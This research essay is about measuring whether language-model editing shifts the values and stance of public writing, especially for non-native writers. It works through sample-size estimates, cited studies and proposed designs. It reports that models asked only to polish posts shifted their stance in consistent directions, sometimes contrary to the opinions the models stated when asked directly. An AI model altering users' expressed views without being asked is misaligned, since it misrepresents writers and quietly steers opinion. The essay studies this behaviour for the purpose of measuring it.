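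## Detecting drift in a whole body of writing

Even if a language model shifts the values in every text it edits, the shift may be hard to detect in public writing as a whole, because texts that no model has edited dilute it. Under plausible assumptions, a researcher would need tens of thousands of texts to detect the shift, and perhaps millions to show that it is larger for non-native writers. No study on the preprint server arXiv appears to have scored values or stance in texts from before and after 2022 in several languages. The closest studies measured words, novelty or political slant.

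### How a shift gets diluted

The basic calculation is

corpus shift = share of affected texts × average shift per affected text

Liu and colleagues' biomedical estimate for non-English-speaking countries gives a share of about 0.19, although it counts sentences and hardly registers light corrections. Nobody has measured the average shift in values for non-native writers' texts, so the 0.15 standard deviations used here is an assumption. The corpus average then moves by 0.19 × 0.15 = 0.0285, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting this shift takes roughly 20,000 texts from before adoption and 20,000 from after, by the rule used earlier for opinion experiments (16/*d*² per group for an 80% chance of detection).

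Comparing non-native with native writers is much harder because both groups use models. The table shows results for different shifts per text, with assumed shares of 0.19 and 0.17, which are close to the biomedical estimates.

| Shift per non-native text | Shift per native text | Difference between the groups | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.003 | 1.8 million |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0125 | 100,000 |
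| 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.0008 | 25 million |

If models change everyone's texts equally, the 0.02 gap in adoption produces almost no difference, and Liu and colleagues' collection of about two million papers would be too small to reveal it. If models change non-native drafts somewhat more, perhaps because those drafts start further from the model's default, the difference becomes feasible to detect. In the last row, heavier use and a smaller shift almost cancel out.

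These numbers are optimistic because they apply only if the two groups had the same average before ChatGPT. If the averages already differed, a researcher must subtract that earlier difference. This requires estimating four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of texts needed in each group and period. If half of the variation in scores comes from the scoring software's error, the number doubles again.

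### Evidence that edits share a direction

The formula matters only if edits tend to push in the same direction. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using English social media posts on subjects such as abortion, feminism and atheism. They told models from five families to improve the posts while preserving their voice and meaning. Software scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing by comparing it with posts that people had labelled.

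All the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested shifted posts in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Gemma-3-12b, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". Nobody had asked for these changes, so they count as value drift in stance. The stance scores may partly reflect tone, because an edit that makes a post more enthusiastic could also make it resemble posts in favour. But tone can't easily explain the opposite result for atheism. The scores also moved in the expected directions when the researchers gave the models an ideology to adopt. They didn't study non-native writers separately.

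The opinions that models gave when asked directly correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). On atheism, their answers were favourable, but their edits made posts less favourable. A survey of a model's default opinions can therefore predict the wrong direction of drift.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read edited posts and adjust their opinions. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their initial opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they read. In the simplest version, a model edits everyone's posts and moves each a fraction *k* of the way towards its own neutral point. The population's average opinion eventually shifts by the effect of a single round of editing multiplied by

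(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)*k*)

If λ is 0.3 and *k* is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9. If λ is 0.1, meaning that people hold less firmly to their initial opinions, it is about 4.7. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-round effect. The simple product leaves out this feedback. But the simulations assume that readers never discount polished posts, and nobody has observed such amplification in practice.

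### Changes that an average hides

Models can change many texts without moving the average. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a position on each of 112 debate topics and had them write an argument for it. Each model then read its own argument without seeing the original instruction and chose which of five positions the argument expressed. With the standard prompts, no model chose the original position in more than 70% of cases.

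GPT-5.4 recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but "agree" only 14.7%, and it often mistook moderate positions for extreme ones. Because supporters and opponents shift in opposite directions, these changes can cancel out in the average. Researchers should therefore report both the average and how many texts moved from each position to each other position.

The experiment exaggerates the risk of polishing, because the models started from a label and had no draft to preserve. A comparison with human readers on one topic also suggested that the errors arose in both writing and reading.

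### Paired drafts and final versions

The most direct design compares authors' drafts with the published versions, and it requires a record of the tools each author used in between. It assumes that, without a model, the values in a text would have changed only as much between draft and publication as they did in similar texts from before ChatGPT.

This design needs far fewer texts. If the scores of drafts and final versions have a correlation of 0.9, the differences between them have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.45. Detecting an average shift of 0.15 then takes only about 70 pairs, provided that a model edited all of them.

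Suitable archives exist, such as *CASIMIR* (2024), a collection of 15,646 scientific articles in multiple versions from OpenReview, a website where researchers submit and review papers. But reviewers influence the later versions, so if an author weakens a conclusion, a reviewer may have demanded it. Drafts from after 2022 raise another problem. If a writer composed the draft with a model, it already contains the model's influence, and comparing it with the final version would underestimate the shift.

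Researchers also can't tell from paired drafts how common model editing is, so they need a separate estimate of the share of texts edited by models to predict a shift across a whole corpus.

### The same authors before and after adoption

Another design follows authors over time. It needs several texts per author from before and after they started using a model, along with the date they started. It assumes that, without the model, these authors' values would have changed in the same way as those of similar authors who didn't use one. This assumption fails if people start using a model when they change jobs or move to a new subject.

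It is hard to establish when an author began using a language model. Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption from the author's first abstract that looked like model output. In a study of values, this method could create a false effect. If both the detector and the value score respond to promotional language, the apparent adoption date will tend to fall on an unusually promotional abstract, even if its author wrote it without a model. Excluding that abstract would help, but dating adoption from usage records or a survey would be better.

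Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as the cutoff for every user, so they did not need to know when each person adopted it. They analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users of Reddit's largest political forum, from the three months on either side of the release and the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans had favoured in Congress in 2021, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants".

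After the release, liberal-leaning users' comments moved 0.003 further towards the liberal end compared with the previous year, and conservative-leaning users' comments moved the same amount towards the conservative end. Wang and colleagues calculate that this would push a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They attribute the change to models echoing the posts that users reply to. When they repeated the analysis with earlier dates, including one close to the midterm elections, they found no similar polarization.

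However, the way they classified users could produce the same pattern without ChatGPT. They labelled users liberal or conservative from comments written between June and the start of December 2021, which covers the autumn of the comparison year but not the following winter.

Suppose a user with no political lean happens to write "gun violence" twice in October 2021, and the study labels this user liberal. That winter, the user's comments return to neutral, which looks like a move to the right. A year later, the comments are neutral in both seasons, so they show no move. Subtracting the first year's change from the second's therefore gives an apparent shift to the left. Users labelled conservative by chance appear to shift to the right for the same reason.

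This artefact should be largest for people who post rarely, since their averages depend more on chance. Wang and colleagues did find a much larger effect among less active users, about four times as large among liberals, but they attribute it to heavier ChatGPT use. Their evidence for that use is also weak, because OpenAI's older detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, even though most of the study period preceded ChatGPT. Labelling users from comments written before September 2021 would be a straightforward way to test for the artefact. As it stands, the study is poor evidence that models changed the forum's politics, and it doesn't compare writers by first language.

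### Language groups around late 2022

The third design is a difference-in-differences comparison of two language groups, like the one in biomedicine. It requires texts by both groups from several years before and after ChatGPT's release, scored on the same scale. The key assumption is that the groups would have changed in parallel if ChatGPT had not been released.

The design can miss drift entirely, because subtracting one group's change from the other's also removes any shift they share. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the estimate from their comparison of Chinese authors with British and American ones as a lower bound on the effect of models on style. Earlier trends can also be mistaken for the effect of models. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) reports that abstracts on arXiv were already becoming more objective in tone before ChatGPT, and that the trend then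 accelerated. Researchers need data from enough earlier years to tell whether a trend has accelerated or just continued.

Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, provide a useful template. They divided 13,847 articles, published from 2020 to 2025 in 44 journals, by whether the first author worked in one of six English-dominant countries. They used a model trained on scientific papers to convert each article's title and abstract into an embedding, then measured the article's novelty as its distance from the ten most similar articles published in the previous two years.

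After 2022, novelty in the non-English-dominant group fell by 0.176 standard deviations relative to the other group, or about seven percentile points. The group had started about 0.20 standard deviations higher, so the two groups became more alike. The table shows the results from other versions of the analysis.

| Version of the analysis | Relative change in novelty | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | −0.176 | < 0.001 |
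| Adjusted for differences between journals | −0.157 | < 0.001 |
| Change dated to 2024 instead of 2023 | −0.137 | < 0.001 |
| Without articles from 2020 and 2021 | −0.132 | 0.015 |
| Only authors who published in both periods | −0.142 | 0.104 |
| False start date of 2022, using only articles from before 2023 | −0.021 | 0.709 |

The false start date produced no effect, which is reassuring, but two years of data before that date are too few to show that the groups were following parallel trends. The estimate for authors who published in both periods is similar to the main estimate but could be due to chance, so new authors may explain some of the change.

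The timing also doesn't fully fit an effect of language models. The estimate was smaller with the later date, though one might expect it to be larger, because many articles published in 2023 must have been written before ChatGPT could have influenced them.

The result is also too large to explain easily as the simple product of adoption and the effect on each article. If adoption had been the same as in biomedicine and models had affected both groups' articles equally, each affected article would have had to lose 8.8 standard deviations of novelty for a 0.02 gap in adoption to cause the 0.176 change, which is implausible. Even if models had affected only the non-English-dominant group, each affected article would have had to lose about 0.9 standard deviations. Adoption may have been much higher in information systems, or models may have influenced which topics people chose, but other causes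 probably contributed. Safari and Babaei don't claim that language models caused the change.

Novelty is not a value either. An article recommending that employers monitor their staff and one condemning the practice could be equally far from earlier work. An article's wording can also become more conventional while its author's priorities stay the same.

A study of drift could keep this design but replace novelty with a value score that researchers have checked in both groups. Safari and Babaei standardized novelty within each year, which removes any change common to all articles. To preserve that change, the new study would need to standardize against articles from before 2023. It would also need a larger sample. With about 13,800 articles, the design can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.1 standard deviations, which is over 30 times the 0.003 in the earlier calculation.

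### News in 34 languages

The broadest multilingual comparison, Juzek's (2026) *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, measures word frequency. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared its continuations with the real second halves to find the 20 content words that the model overused most in each language. Juzek then checked whether those words had become more common in news from 2023 and 2024.

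Words that the model overuses became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their average change across all 34 was +15.1%. Comparison words that the model and people used equally often fell by 4.5% on average. Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the model's 200 most overused words in 24 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" were in 18. The adjectives are more closely related to values, because calling something innovative usually praises it. But counting them doesn't show what a text presents favorably or whether its position has changed.

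The overused words also became less common in eight languages, including Persian (−33.2%) and Japanese (−29.9%). The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which news outlet each came from, so a different mix of outlets could explain such changes. In a collection this large, nearly every difference is statistically significant, whatever its cause. A study that gathers millions of texts to detect a shift of 0.003 would face the same problem, since a small change in its sources could easily have a larger effect than the drift.

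### Other reasons a corpus might change

New authors can change the average even if nobody changes their values. Suppose newcomers write 10% of the texts after 2022 and score 0.3 standard deviations higher than established authors. The average then rises by 0.03 standard deviations, as much as the expected drift. Language models may even have helped the newcomers publish, which would change who gets published without altering anyone's text. Following only established authors avoids this problem but shrinks the sample, to 3,239 articles in Safari and Babaei's study.

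The topics people write about also change. ChatGPT became a new subject, and articles on automation may express different values from articles on accounting software. To control for this, researchers can compare texts on the same topic, or choose a genre in which writers answer the same question every year, such as some application essays.

Events can shift opinion while a tool is spreading. The US Supreme Court's abortion ruling came in June 2022, and the midterm elections came three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Using several languages helps, because a national event should mostly affect writing in one country. Comparing genres with heavy and light model use within each country would help further.

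People may also imitate models without using them to write. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts and found a surge in words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In an accompanying experiment, a short chat with a model changed the words people used in speech afterwards. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a more moderate change in unscripted speech and notes that nobody can observe how people would have spoken without language models.

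Conversations with a model may affect values as well as vocabulary. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who interacted with language models, including participants from the United States, temporarily gave more priority to personal values and less to social ones. Discussing an essay with a model could therefore change what someone writes, even if the model doesn't edit the text. Comparing paired drafts would miss this influence because it is already in the first draft. A before-and-after comparison of a whole corpus would include it but couldn't distinguish it from the effects of editing.

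### The most informative feasible study

The best place to start is drafts written before ChatGPT's release, because no chatbot could have influenced them. Park and colleagues' Wordvice archive contains many such drafts with their human-edited versions, including admissions documents, in which personal values matter. The editors made a median of 196 edits per document but barely changed its length, so the archive shows what substantial human editing does. Researchers would need Wordvice's permission and a way to protect its clients' privacy.

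They could then ask several current models to edit the same drafts twice, once to correct the grammar and once to improve the text. The main result would be the difference in value scores between the model's version and the human editor's. Bilingual readers would check a sample.

The drafts should come from writers with at least four first languages, including some whose speakers tend to hold values close to the models' defaults and some whose speakers don't. With 500 drafts per language and the same correlation of 0.9 between versions, the study could detect a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations in each language. For translation, bilingual writers could supply essays in their first language, and both professional translators and models could translate each essay into English.

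A cheaper pilot could use Uluslu and colleagues' 450 learner essays, whose writers' first languages include Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. With all 450 essays, the pilot could detect a shift as small as about 0.06, but with the 50 for any one language, it could detect only shifts of about 0.18 or more. The experts' minimal corrections to these essays are a suitable comparison when a model is asked to correct grammar, but not when it is asked to improve the text.

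The next step would be to show some of the writers the edited texts, let them undo changes, and measure the shift in values that remains in the version they would publish. Researchers could multiply this shift by the share of model-edited texts in the same genre to predict the shift in public writing, then compare the prediction with published texts from before and after 2022. If the values in published texts moved in the predicted direction, and moved most in the genres and language groups that use models most, editing would be a likely cause. If they moved much more than predicted, that would suggest imitation, feedback between readers and writers, or a change unrelated to language models.
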